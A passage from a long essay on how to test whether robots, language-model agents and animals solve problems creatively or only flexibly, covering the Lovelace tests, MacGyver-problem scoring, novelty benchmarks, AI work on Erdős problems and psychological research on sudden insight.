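| Changing one's own standards | A robot that comes to prefer quiet deliveries and uses a stored grasp | Flexibility with fixed goals |
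| Conscious intention | A person who changes grip for a ball | Mechanism only |
| Repeated, goal-directed success with new problems | A robot that adapts its grasp to each new object | Mechanism only |
| Maintaining one's own existence | An animal that escapes a new predator with an old trick | Mechanism only |
| Learning from each experience | A robot that adds grasps with practice | Mechanism only |
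| Rescoping or hyperpolation | None, if the new frame or dimension was not available before | Flexibility, once one has fixed the level of description and the starting point |

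## Tests meant to separate creative from flexible systems

To test whether a new robot could work out how to use the tray by itself, the owner of the storeroom needs a record of what the robot could already do, a problem that nothing in this record solves, and evidence that the solution came neither from the training data nor from a person. Seeing the robot free the box once is not enough, because it may have already stored the movement, copied it from a training video or received it from an engineer.

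For a planner with named actions, the tester can save the list of actions beforehand and search exhaustively for a plan that uses only those actions. If there is none, the problem lies outside the robot's range. A matched easier problem helps to rule out other reasons for failure, and the light-switch example in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* includes one. In the easier version, a box blocks the exit of a nine-square room, and the robot can leave by pushing it aside. The harder version adds a switch that something must hold down. A robot that solves only the easier version can move, push and find the door, so its failure on the harder one probably comes from the missing action.

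Systems trained on large collections of text, images or video are harder to test, because no such record exists for them.

### The Lovelace tests

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) named a test after her in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They were dissatisfied with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, because it encourages designers to build programs that trick people. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, summarises their alternative. An agent passes if

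1. it produces some output,
2. the output results from processes the agent can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke, and
3. the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

Riedl reports the criticism that no machine can pass the test, because anyone able to build the agent could also explain its output, given enough time. This would hold even for a learning system, since its builder could work out what data had led to the result.

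Limiting the time a designer has to explain a system's behavior makes the test passable, but a merely flexible system can then pass while a creative one fails. If a trained neural network tilts a robot's gripper in an odd way to hold a melon, and its designer cannot say why after a week of study, the robot passes, though it has only adjusted a grasp. A planner that invents scooping and records every requirement it dropped would fail, because its designer could use the record to explain what it did.

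Riedl's version, Lovelace 2.0, drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. The agent passes if the evaluator judges that its product is of that type and meets the constraints. A referee who knows the field can veto combinations of type and constraints that would be unrealistic for an average person. In Riedl's example, the evaluator asks for a love story in which aliens abduct the boy and a talking cat helps the girl save the world. The story need not be beautiful, or better than an unskilled amateur could write.

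To compare agents, each evaluator sets a series of tests, with one constraint in the first, two in the second and so on, until the agent fails. Riedl describes an agent's score as the average number of tests it passes, but his formula averages the numbers of the tests it fails. Suppose three evaluators see an agent first fail at tests 4, 6 and 3. It has passed 3, 5 and 2 tests, an average of 3.3, but the formula gives 4.3. This mistake adds one to every agent's score, so it doesn't change the ranking. A bigger problem is that constraints differ in difficulty. For example, setting a story on a Tuesday is much easier than making every sentence a palindrome. Riedl leaves measuring this difficulty to future work.

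An agent can do well on Lovelace 2.0 by being flexible. Nobody records what the agent could already write, and the test rewards handling many different requests, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues mean by flexibility. In Riedl's example, the evaluator also supplies the strange combination of aliens and a talking cat. In 2014, Riedl could say that no story generator would pass, because most needed a prepared description of the story's domain. Language models do not need one, and they routinely write to order.

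The evaluator could make the test stricter by basing the constraints on a record of the agent's abilities. If a robot can only grip, drag, push and twist, the evaluator can ask it to get the box out without doing any of these. The task is then a MacGyver problem, provided some other action would work.

### Scoring MacGyver problems

Sarathy and Scheutz propose three groups of measures for such problems and recommend combining them.

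Problem-centred measures describe how hard a problem is, regardless of which solution the agent finds. They include the distance from the start to the goal, the size of the agent's initial domain, the size of the smallest domain that contains both start and goal, and the number of dead ends. A dead end is a state from which the agent can never solve the problem, for example because it has jammed the box too deep for any tool to reach.

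Solution-centred measures describe what the agent did. One can count the changes to its domain, the heuristics and cues it used and the steps in its plan, and measure the time it took. Combining these measures with problem difficulty allows partial credit, so an agent that gets halfway through a very hard problem could score higher than one that solves easy ones.

Agent-centred measures take the agent's body and knowledge into account, so a robot vacuum cleaner, which has no arm, would not lose marks for failing to pick up a block. They also cover change over time, such as whether an agent applies what it learned from one problem to the next. Sarathy and Scheutz suggest games in which one agent designs MacGyver problems for another, which would test how well agents both invent and solve problems.

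The first two groups together can help to distinguish a guided search from a lucky one. Suppose again that the world contains 20 actions, the robot knows 6, and a problem needs one particular action from the missing 14. A robot that tries them in random order needs 7.5 attempts on average. If the problem needs a particular pair of the missing actions, there are 91 possible pairs and the average rises to 46. A random search has a 1 in 7 chance of finding the single missing action within two attempts, so a robot that does this once may have been lucky. The chance of doing it on three unrelated problems is 1 in 343, which makes a useful heuristic the better explanation.

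Sarathy and Scheutz do not say how to weigh the measures, and a high value on some of them can be either a good or a bad sign. They suggest the number of domain changes as a measure of cleverness, but a robot that makes five changes when one would have worked is not cleverer than one that makes a single change. Comparing the number of changes with the smallest number that would have worked avoids this problem, at least in a domain small enough for someone to calculate the minimum.

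A 2023 dataset, also named after MacGyver, contains written problems of this kind for language models. Answering a written problem well is weaker evidence than solving one in Cup World, because the answer may be in the model's training data and nobody has to carry it out.

### Changing the task partway through

Researchers in open-world learning study agents whose surroundings change in ways the agents haven't been told about. Much of their method comes from SAIL-ON, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. In a typical test, the agent performs a task under normal conditions, then continues after the tester introduces a novelty.

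*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes such a test for an agent that plays Monopoly. The evaluators changed rents and mortgage rates, rearranged the properties on the board, or introduced new kinds of property and action. They kept the details secret from the agent's developers, so the novelties were new to the developers as well as to the agent, which is what Chollet demands. The evaluators scored how often the agent won before the change and how often it detected the change without a false alarm. They also calculated

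novelty reaction performance = the agent's win rate after the change / a baseline agent's win rate before it

This score is similar to the robustness ratio but compares two different agents. If the baseline agent wins 60% of its games, and the tested agent wins 90% before the change and 66% after it, the score is 66/60 = 1.1. The tested agent's robustness ratio is only 66/90 = 0.73.

Other tests also measure recovery. *NovGrid* (2022), a set of grid-world tasks, defines "resilience" as how much better the agent performs than a random agent after the change but before any adaptation. It also measures how fast the agent adapts and how well it finally performs. Its example agent needed about 300,000 more training steps before its performance stabilized again. *NovelGym* (2024) likewise treats the immediate effect of a novelty as a sign of robustness, then lets the agent adapt before the final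 evaluation.

Testers also have to decide whether to tell the agent that something has changed. *NovPhy* (2023), which tests physical reasoning, has both an informed and an uninformed version. In the uninformed version, the agent must also report the task at which it believes the novelty appeared. This matters for creativity because an agent has to notice an impasse before it can respond to one. Sarathy and Scheutz put impasse detection first on their list of abilities needed for MacGyver problems. If the agent is told that its old approach no longer works, the test doesn't fully measure this ability.

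An agent can earn points for noticing a novelty even if it finds no solution. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives half marks to an agent that detects the novelty and understands it just well enough to justify aborting the mission. By the same rule, a storeroom robot would score 0.5 for stopping and calling a person, which is sensible but neither flexible nor creative.

The same protocol, with one addition, can separate all three abilities. Suppose a robot delivers 90% of its boxes. The tester then wets the floor, replaces the boxes with balls, or lets every box fall into the gap, and runs three copies of the robot after each change. The frozen copy may not adapt. The searching copy may use everything it has stored, in any order and without a time limit, but may not add an action. The full robot may also add actions. The success rates below are invented.

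| Change | Full robot over time | Frozen copy | Searching copy, at the end | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 0.90, then 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Robust |
| Balls instead of boxes | 0.90, then 0.40, then 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.88 | Flexible |
| Boxes in the gap | 0.90, then 0 until it finds a new action, then 0.80 | 0 | 0 | Candidate for creative |

The full robot's curve alone would not be enough to tell whether the robot is creative, flexible or robust. A robot with fifty stored set-ups that tries the right one last would also stay at 0 for a while and then rise to 0.80, but its searching copy would reach 0.80 too. A robot that invents scooping in simulation before it moves might show no drop and look robust, but its frozen copy would score 0.

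The last row still describes only a candidate for creativity, because the robot may have found the action by blind trial. The result again depends on how finely the tester describes actions. A neural network has no list of actions for a searching copy to go through, so the tester would have to use Dorin and Korb's comparison of probabilities instead.

### Novelty in machine-learning agents

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to measure creativity in language-model agents at work. It uses ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, each with between 877 and 3,747 solutions published by people. An agent had eight hours and at most ten episodes per run. An episode begins with a new plan and ends when the code produces a valid score, so it includes any failed attempts along the way.

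Bhushan and colleagues measured usefulness by how far a solution closes the gap between a sample submission and the best human entry:

impact = (score − sample score) / (best human score − sample score)

With a sample score of 0.50 and a best score of 0.90, a solution that scores 0.80 has an impact of 0.75.

Novelty to the agent was rated by comparing each episode with earlier ones in the same run, on a scale from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). Three people rated 300 episodes, and GPT-5 then rated them using the same instructions. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Distances between numerical summaries of the solutions reached 0.64 at best. For novelty in history, a program found the most similar published human solutions, and GPT-5 then judged how much the agent's approach differed from them.

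Novelty to the agent declined over a run, faster than it did for human competitors. In one group of agents, the share of reasoning that concerned fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% early on to about 25% by the end. Changes in novelty were almost unrelated to changes in impact, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.06.

The table shows historical novelty. AIDE and AIRA-Dojo are programs that run a language model as an agent. The human solutions are medal-winning entries from after the competitions ended.

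| Solutions | Novelty (0–4) | Runs that reached medal level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with AIDE | 1.42 | 21.25% |
| Qwen3-32B with AIDE | 0.84 | 10.85% |
| Qwen3-32B with AIRA-Dojo | 0.80 | – |
| Human gold medals | 0.74 | – |
| Human silver medals | 0.52 | – |
| Human bronze medals | 0.29 | – |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 | – |

GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of gold medallists, but only about one in five of its runs reached medal level. Among people, those who won better medals had more novel solutions. Bhushan and colleagues included the last row, which scores solutions to the wrong problem, as an upper limit to show that the agents were not merely producing irrelevant answers. That row had the highest novelty score, so a high score alone doesn't show that a solution works.

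In one run on pictures of diseased cassava leaves, the agent had found a highly novel approach by its fourth episode, then kept refining it and got the same accuracy six times in a row. This resembles an impasse that the agent did not detect. More generally, when agents reached a very novel but not very useful solution, they went on to refine it in 87% of cases, and the typical gain was zero.

The study measures how widely agents explore, but it cannot separate creativity from flexibility. Under its instructions, switching from training one model to combining several counts as exploratory, although textbooks teach both methods. An agent that worked through a memorised list of ten methods would therefore score well on the measure of what is new to the agent, because the comparison covers only one run and leaves out what the model learned in training. The historical measure is stricter, but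 a technique from the research literature still counts as new if nobody had published it for that competition. The results are also weak evidence about the best current models, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

### When the answer was already known

Contamination, the presence of a test's solutions in a model's training data, can make a recalled answer look like an original one. A related problem arises when a model looks up the answer during the test. In autumn 2025, an OpenAI vice-president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had searched the internet and reproduced solutions that nobody had noticed. The result was useful, but it came from an intensive literature search.

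Soon afterwards, the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124, open for more than thirty years. A proof checker confirmed that this proof was correct, but the model had solved an easy version of the problem. Two of Erdős's three papers on the problem had left out a condition, and without it the statement follows from a known result. A tester therefore has to check how the problem is stated as well as whether the answer is correct.

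Contamination also has degrees, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses a range described by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, a model repeats a complete solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it applies and recombines known techniques in ways that would count as legitimate research by a person. Keeping the answers secret prevents a model from repeating them but not from recombining known techniques, the behaviour that looks most like flexibility.

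### Open problems as a test

A system can't have memorised a complete solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Isolated successes on open problems are still a poor test, because companies tend to announce successes and not failures, and outsiders rarely know how much computing or human help each success took. In January 2026, AI attempts on Erdős problems had a success rate of 1 to 2%, mostly on easier problems, according to a database described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

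Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark to deal with this. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each had to be interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it has an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the given statement from permitted axioms.

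In the first run, an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third, but this cost $405, which was over budget, so it did not count. So whether a system could reach a solution depended on the budget, much as it depends on the number of steps in Ritchie's framework. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 per solved conjecture.

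| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | A sequence of matrices, essentially the same in both disproofs |
| 74 (colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | Elementary, with three distinct arguments |
| 126 (primes that divide sums of pairs) | Proved | 4 of 4 | Elementary, with three distinct arguments |
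| 548 (trees inside graphs with many edges) | Proved | 1 of 3 | A short counting argument |
| 571 (how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller one) | Proved | 1 of 3 | The hardest of the five, and its relation to earlier work is unclear |

The proof for problem 548 shows how difficult it is to classify such a solution. Take a graph with *n* vertices and *m* edges, and a tree with *k* vertices. Astra's proof looks at every way of putting the graph's vertices in order and counts how often an edge joins the first vertex to a later one. The exact total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, an inductive argument shows that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing both by 2(*n* − 1)! gives

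*m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2

Any graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree, as Erdős and Sós conjectured in 1962. Calculating one total in two ways is an old technique in this field, but the choice of what to count is new, and mathematicians had missed it for more than sixty years.

The result is creative by the standard definition, since it is valuable and apparently new in history. It is less clear whether Astra changed its problem space. Every accepted proof follows from Lean's standard axioms, so at that level all five solutions are exploration. Astra might have changed the space at the level of the concepts a mathematician would think of using, but nobody has a list of the concepts it could already use. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging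 of old ones.

Repeated attempts at the same problem add some information. The six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, with no published solution to copy. That is better evidence of a general ability to solve problems of that kind than six identical disproofs, which might have been memorised, but the ability could still be flexibility rather than creativity.

We can learn more about a solution's method from what mathematicians do with it afterwards. GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved Erdős problem 1196 in about 80 minutes, and Tao commented that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. In Boden's terms, that is combinational creativity. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946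 conjecture about points at equal distances. Within a week, people had adapted the central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A method that helps other people solve further problems is closer to Kekulé's ring than a trick that works once. But this kind of evidence is available only after the test, and it depends on who happens to take up the method.

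A model that has the ideas for a proof can still score low on the benchmark, because it also has to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. The written disproof of the 1946 conjecture took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the proof needed.

A benchmark of open problems also loses problems as they are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The solutions were produced outside the benchmark, without its limits on money and time. Because the published proofs may appear in later models' training data, Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before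 a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. The remaining problems will probably be harder on average, so a later model's score on them should not be compared with an earlier score on all 68.

The most famous recent result is also a poor test of an autonomous system, because it is not yet possible to say how much of the idea came from the AI. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published what he says is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups soon declared "full confidence" in its 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge started from a 1969 method and replaced a step that fails for whole numbers with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long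 the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, but he has not published a human-readable version and admits that he does not yet fully understand Claude's part. If the proof stands, the two together produced something new and valuable. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems solved within a few months "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance", and a test has to distinguish these two cases.

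Even a perfect score would not demonstrate every part of mathematical creativity. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the benchmark tests problem solving but not problem finding, and finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

### Measuring flexibility instead

Some researchers prefer not to test for creativity directly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, which include memory, reasoning and problem solving but not creativity. It proposes testing each faculty with unpublished tasks, comparing the system with a representative sample of adults with secondary education, and reporting the percentage it outperforms.

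Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out for two reasons. Judgements of quality are subjective and differ from field to field, especially for products with entirely new features. Producing new, high-quality things may also simply be a general feature of intelligent behaviour. They therefore suggest measuring processes that contribute to creativity, including knowledge of the world, problem solving and cognitive flexibility, by which they mean the ability to switch between ways of thinking and generate many distinct ideas.

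The first reason is convincing for poems and paintings but much weaker for a box that has to reach a bench or a conjecture that needs a proof. There is some evidence against the second. Bhushan and colleagues cite AGC-Bench, a study of 83 language models in which creativity scores formed a common factor separable from general reasoning. The creativity tests therefore have something in common besides reasoning, but it may not be what people mean by creativity. Bhushan and colleagues also cite work showing that automated measures tend to favour novelty of style over novelty of ideas.

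The storeroom owner could not learn from a high cognitive flexibility score whether a robot can free a box when all its known actions fail. The robot could switch quickly among fifty stored grasps and list many distinct uses for a tray, but be unable to turn any of those uses into a new action. The problem-solving tasks could test for this if some of them fall outside the system's recorded abilities and the tester reports those results separately. For a planner with a known list of actions, the owner would then have one success rate for problems that stored actions can solve and another for problems that need a new action, without anyone having to agree on a definition of creativity.

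## Whether a creative gain must be large and sudden

Changes in a robot's success rate over time might also distinguish the three abilities. Under this proposal, robustness prevents a loss, flexibility brings gains that grow with practice, and creativity brings a large gain without intermediate steps. The storeroom robot's made-up success rates in the previous section followed this pattern. They dipped slightly on the wet floor, recovered with balls, and stayed at zero with boxes in the gap until the robot found a new action.

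Colin and colleagues make a claim similar to the last part of this proposal, writing that insight brings a sudden rise in performance, whereas other optimisation methods often improve gradually, which people typically do not. The part about flexibility fits what Mayer and colleagues call learning to learn, in which a system gets better at each task both with training and with the number of tasks it has met. But flexible gains can also be sudden. A robot that already has a grasp for melons will succeed with balls as soon as it switches to that grasp, because it practised the grasp earlier.

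### Large gains and sudden gains

A gain can be large without being sudden. A robot learning a new grasp for balls might raise its success rate from 10% to 90% over 400 deliveries, gaining one percentage point every five deliveries. A gain can also be sudden but small. Suppose one box in 200 falls into the gap and the robot delivers all the others. On the day it discovers a reliable way to scoop with the tray, its success rate rises from 99.5% to 100%.

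If the tester counts only boxes in the gap, the same discovery raises the success rate from 0 to 100%. The size of a gain therefore depends on which tasks the tester includes, and it is weak evidence of how original the solution was. Whether the gain looks sudden depends on how often the tester measures performance. Someone who measures the first robot only before and after its 400 deliveries will see a single jump of 80 points.

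It also matters what is supposed to change suddenly, because a robot can change its representation of a problem in an instant and still improve slowly. For example, it might have the idea of scooping, succeed in 5% of its first attempts and need a month of practice to reach 80%. Colin and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent that plans before it acts. When such an agent switches to a new approach, an observer will probably notice nothing, except perhaps an "Aha!".

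### The evidence for sudden insight

The classic evidence for suddenness comes from an experiment that the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported in 1917. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) describes it. Six chimpanzees were in a room with a banana out of reach in one corner and a small wooden crate about 2.5 metres away. All six jumped for the banana and failed. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the right spot, sprang up and tore the banana down.

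Köhler argued that his chimpanzees had insight because they paused quietly before solving a problem, then began the solution suddenly and carried it out smoothly. An animal that learned only by trial and error would more likely have made mistakes and had partial successes on the way. But Köhler could only watch the chimpanzees, not ask them whether they had felt the solution coming.

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, studied this question in people. Every 15 seconds while they worked on a problem, participants marked how close they felt to the answer on a line from "cold" to "hot". Earlier researchers had classed some of the problems as needing insight. In one of these, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and participants had to work out when the lilies cover half of it (day 59). The other problems were step-by-step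 puzzles in the first experiment and school algebra in the second.

Metcalfe and Wiebe then compared how far each person's ratings had risen by the last mark before a correct answer. The ratings tended to climb during the final minute of work on algebra problems, but on insight problems they changed little until the answer came. The average correlation between the type of problem and the rise in warmth was 0.26 in the first experiment, with 19 usable participants, and 0.35 in the second, with 39.

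These correlations are modest. They use gamma, which compares pairs of problems that the same person solved, one of each type. A gamma of 0.35 means that the algebra problem showed the larger rise in about 68% of such pairs, excluding ties. The difference also does not always appear. When people tried to work out how magic tricks were done, their warmth ratings were similar for solutions they attributed to insight and for other solutions.

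The choice of problems may also have contributed to the result. Metcalfe and Wiebe felt free to leave out supposed insight problems that people in earlier experiments had described as a grind. They admit that they had no clear criterion for an insight problem, and they propose defining one by the pattern of warmth ratings. But if insight is sudden by definition, its suddenness cannot also be a discovery about creative thinking.

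Moreover, the ratings show how close people felt to a solution, and someone may get nearer to an insight without feeling it. Other results from the second experiment suggest that people knew little about their own progress on insight problems. Their predictions of which ones they would solve had a correlation of only 0.08 with their success, compared with 0.40 for algebra. How often the whole group solved a problem was a much better guide to whether a given person would solve it, with a correlation of 0.77.

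### What happens before the "aha"

In *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such hidden progress by filming mathematicians working alone at blackboards. According to Times Higher Education's *Scientists show signs of 'eureka moments' before they happen*, there were six, all at PhD level. The mathematicians tried to prove statements from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, which is so hard that the median score in most years is zero or one out of 120.

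Over 14 sessions, the researchers recorded 4,653 occasions on which a mathematician's attention moved from one equation or diagram on the board to another. They also noted 27 moments when someone voiced a sudden insight, for example by saying "Oh I see!". For each shift of attention, they calculated

surprisal = −log₂ *P*(this shift, given the recent shifts)

If a mathematician looks from an equation to the diagram beside it half the time, that shift has a surprisal of 1 bit. A shift that happens one time in 16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. Tabatabaeian and colleagues found that such shifts became less predictable leading up to an insight, even when the insight seemed sudden.

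They also built a simple model of how this could happen. A person's understanding *U* runs from 0 (complete misconception) to 1 (perfect understanding) and changes according to

d*U*/d*t* = γ*I* − *F*

*I* is a drive towards new ideas, *F* is the pull of the first idea, and γ is the weight of the drive relative to the pull. The model also adds a little random noise. In the simulations, γ grew slowly and steadily. *U* stayed low until γ reached about 0.26, when the state of confusion stopped being stable and *U* rose sharply towards 1. Similarly, a box pushed slowly over the edge of a bench moves a centimetre at a time until its centre of gravity passes the edge, and then it falls.

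In the model, steady hidden change can end in a sudden visible one, much as in Ohlsson's theory of falling activation. This does not show that people's minds work the same way, and Tabatabaeian and colleagues do not offer the model as a realistic account of thinking. The cause of the unpredictable behaviour is also uncertain. According to Scientific American, an idea that was already forming may have led the mathematicians to connect distant parts of the board, or frustration may have led them to look for new connections, one of which sparked the idea. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers have inferred sudden shifts in understanding from people's behaviour but have not established how the brain produces them.

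The study counted only insights that someone voiced, so it can't show how much mathematical progress is sudden. But it recorded about two per session, so a single proof attempt often involved more than one advance.

### Pigeons with a box and a banana

Epstein and colleagues gave Köhler's problem to eleven pigeons, which don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach things. They taught four of the birds to push a small box towards a green spot, with no banana present, and separately to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana that hung above it. Learning to push took one, four and eight weeks for the three birds whose times they report. The birds also spent time alone with the banana until they stopped jumping or flying at it.

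In the test, the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere. None of the ten birds had ever been rewarded for pushing the box towards the banana. Three of them, trained differently from the other seven, first looked back and forth between the banana and the box, as if confused. Then they rather suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, stopped underneath it, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana.

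| Training | Birds | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a spot, climbing and pecking, no more jumping or flying | 4 | All solved it, three within two minutes and one after 24 minutes, under lights that disturbed it |
| The same, but still jumping and flying | 1 | Solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Pushing without a target, climbing and pecking | 2 | Pushed the box about aimlessly; one solved it after more than 14 minutes |
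| Climbing and pecking, no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, no climbing | 2 | Failed, even with the box already under the banana |

The first three birds met all of Köhler's criteria. They had gone through weeks of gradual learning before the test, though somebody who saw only the test would have reported that the solution came from nothing. Birds that lacked part of this training failed or took much longer. Köhler's chimpanzees may have had similar preparation. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, note that little was known about what the chimpanzees had done with boxes before. Epstein (1987) put the box behind a door in a later experiment, described in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*. A pigeon that had separately learned to open doors, push, climb and peck quickly combined all four skills.

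In the pigeon experiments, the training was gradual, but the birds combined the two skills within minutes the first time they faced the problem. The results therefore suggest that a solution can be sudden and still depend on earlier learning.

Cook and Fowler also tested whether the pigeons understood what the box was for. They first repeated the original result with two birds, which solved the problem in 128 and 166 seconds, one of them on its second test. They then gave pigeons two boxes. The birds had learned to push both equally often but could stand on only one. A pigeon that understood its solution should have moved that one, but the pigeons moved both about equally and without clear direction. Cook and Fowler conclude that the birds had been chaining learned behaviours, each of which created the situation that triggered the next. A sudden and fitting solution can therefore occur without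 an understanding of why it works.

As with the robot's tray, whether the pigeons were creative depends partly on how we list their actions. A bird that could already push a box towards any target was being flexible, but one that could push it only towards a green spot had to extend that action first. The performance curve would look the same in both cases.

### Small steps to a famous result

The psychologist Robert Weisberg has argued that celebrated breakthroughs came from small steps of ordinary thinking, such as remembering, comparing and correcting mistakes. One of his examples is the discovery of the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick took the method of building models from Linus Pauling, who had used it to find a helix in proteins. Their first model had three strands and was wrong. They arrived at the double helix by correcting their assumptions as new evidence came in. Another example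 is Picasso's *Guernica*, for which dozens of preliminary sketches survive.

If Weisberg is right, the gain in these cases was large but came in many small steps, which outsiders missed because they saw only the finished work. A test that required a jump would then exclude some of the best examples of human creativity. Someone who thinks creative gains must be sudden could reply that each small step may have been sudden. Watson, for example, described moving cardboard cut-outs around and suddenly noticing that two different pairs of DNA's bases had the same shape. We can't tell from sketches and notebooks whether the steps were sudden, because they record results and not what happened between them. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that the sudden gain must be large, since each sudden step is only one of many.

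In 1981, Weisberg and Alba also claimed that there was no laboratory evidence for insight, and Metcalfe and Wiebe agree that this was correct at the time. Weisberg and Alba had found that people often failed to solve a problem even after being given the supposed insight. According to Metcalfe and Wiebe, Sternberg and Davidson replied that a puzzle may require other work besides the insight. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the link between insight and a jump in performance. If someone tells the storeroom robot to scoop with the tray, it still has to find the right grip, angle and speed, and its success rate may rise slowly as it does.

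### Novelty by accumulation

Evolution has produced wings, eyes and brains, mostly without any single large step. Pezzulo and Levin make a similar point about individual development. Each of us began as an egg cell, and embryologists have found no step at which a blob of chemicals suddenly acquires a mind.

They also use cooking to show how small steps can build on one another. Milk, flour and heat first give a few simple results, such as flat dough and heated milk. Once cooks use these as ingredients, the dough can become bread or noodles and the milk can become yogurt, and each of those can go into further dishes. Suppose a cook starts with three ingredients, every pair of items makes a different new item, and the cook tries all available pairs in each round. The number of items then grows from 3 to 6, 18, 156 and 12,093. The last round looks like a jump on a graph of the totals, even though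 every step is equally simple, combining two things the cook already has.

Pezzulo and Levin regard this example as limited because the cook recombines things within a fixed problem space. They argue that living things can also redefine the space, as happened when life moved from the sea to the land. Such a change need not be sudden, however, since a problem space can also grow through many small modifications.

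Researchers in artificial life, who try to recreate lifelike processes in software, hardware or chemistry, call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) compare this idea with creativity in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*. One definition they quote describes a system whose components keep evolving new forms "rather than grinding to a halt", and another describes a process in which complexity can increase indefinitely. Neither requires any single step to be large or fast. Some researchers, however, count a lack of major transitions as a sign that a system is not open-ended, but a major transition can take millions of years.

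Soros and colleagues conclude that creativity and open-endedness are not generally the same. Some accounts of open-endedness require novelty but not value. Open-endedness also requires the novelty to continue, and they ask whether researchers would call a system creative if it quickly ran out of new and valuable results. An evolving population, by contrast, could produce something new every day for years without a large, sudden gain.

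How much novelty we see in slow change depends on what we compare it with. Soros and colleagues report Taylor's suggestion to judge the novelty of an evolving system's products against a description of the system at its start rather than its latest state. Each change may be trivial compared with the state before it, but the accumulated result may have been impossible for the original system, which is what transformational creativity requires.

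### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

The best argument that a jump is necessary comes from the definition of a problem space, but it applies only to what an agent can do in principle. A goal is either reachable with the agent's actions or not. Suppose the robot must learn three new actions to free the box, such as holding the tray by its rim, sliding it under the box and tilting it. It cannot free the box with only one or two of them, but it can with all three. In practice, it may succeed in 5% of attempts at first and improve slowly. The last addition may also be tiny, so the argument does not show that the gain must be large.

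Exploratory creativity does not require even this threshold. Colin and colleagues accept that someone could discover theorems by deduction alone, making smooth progress and never restructuring the problem. They report that some researchers regard insight as the only mark of creativity because it can transform the problem space. On that view, a surprising proof found by patient deduction is not creative. The simplicity of the test does not seem to justify excluding such a proof, so a jump is not necessary.

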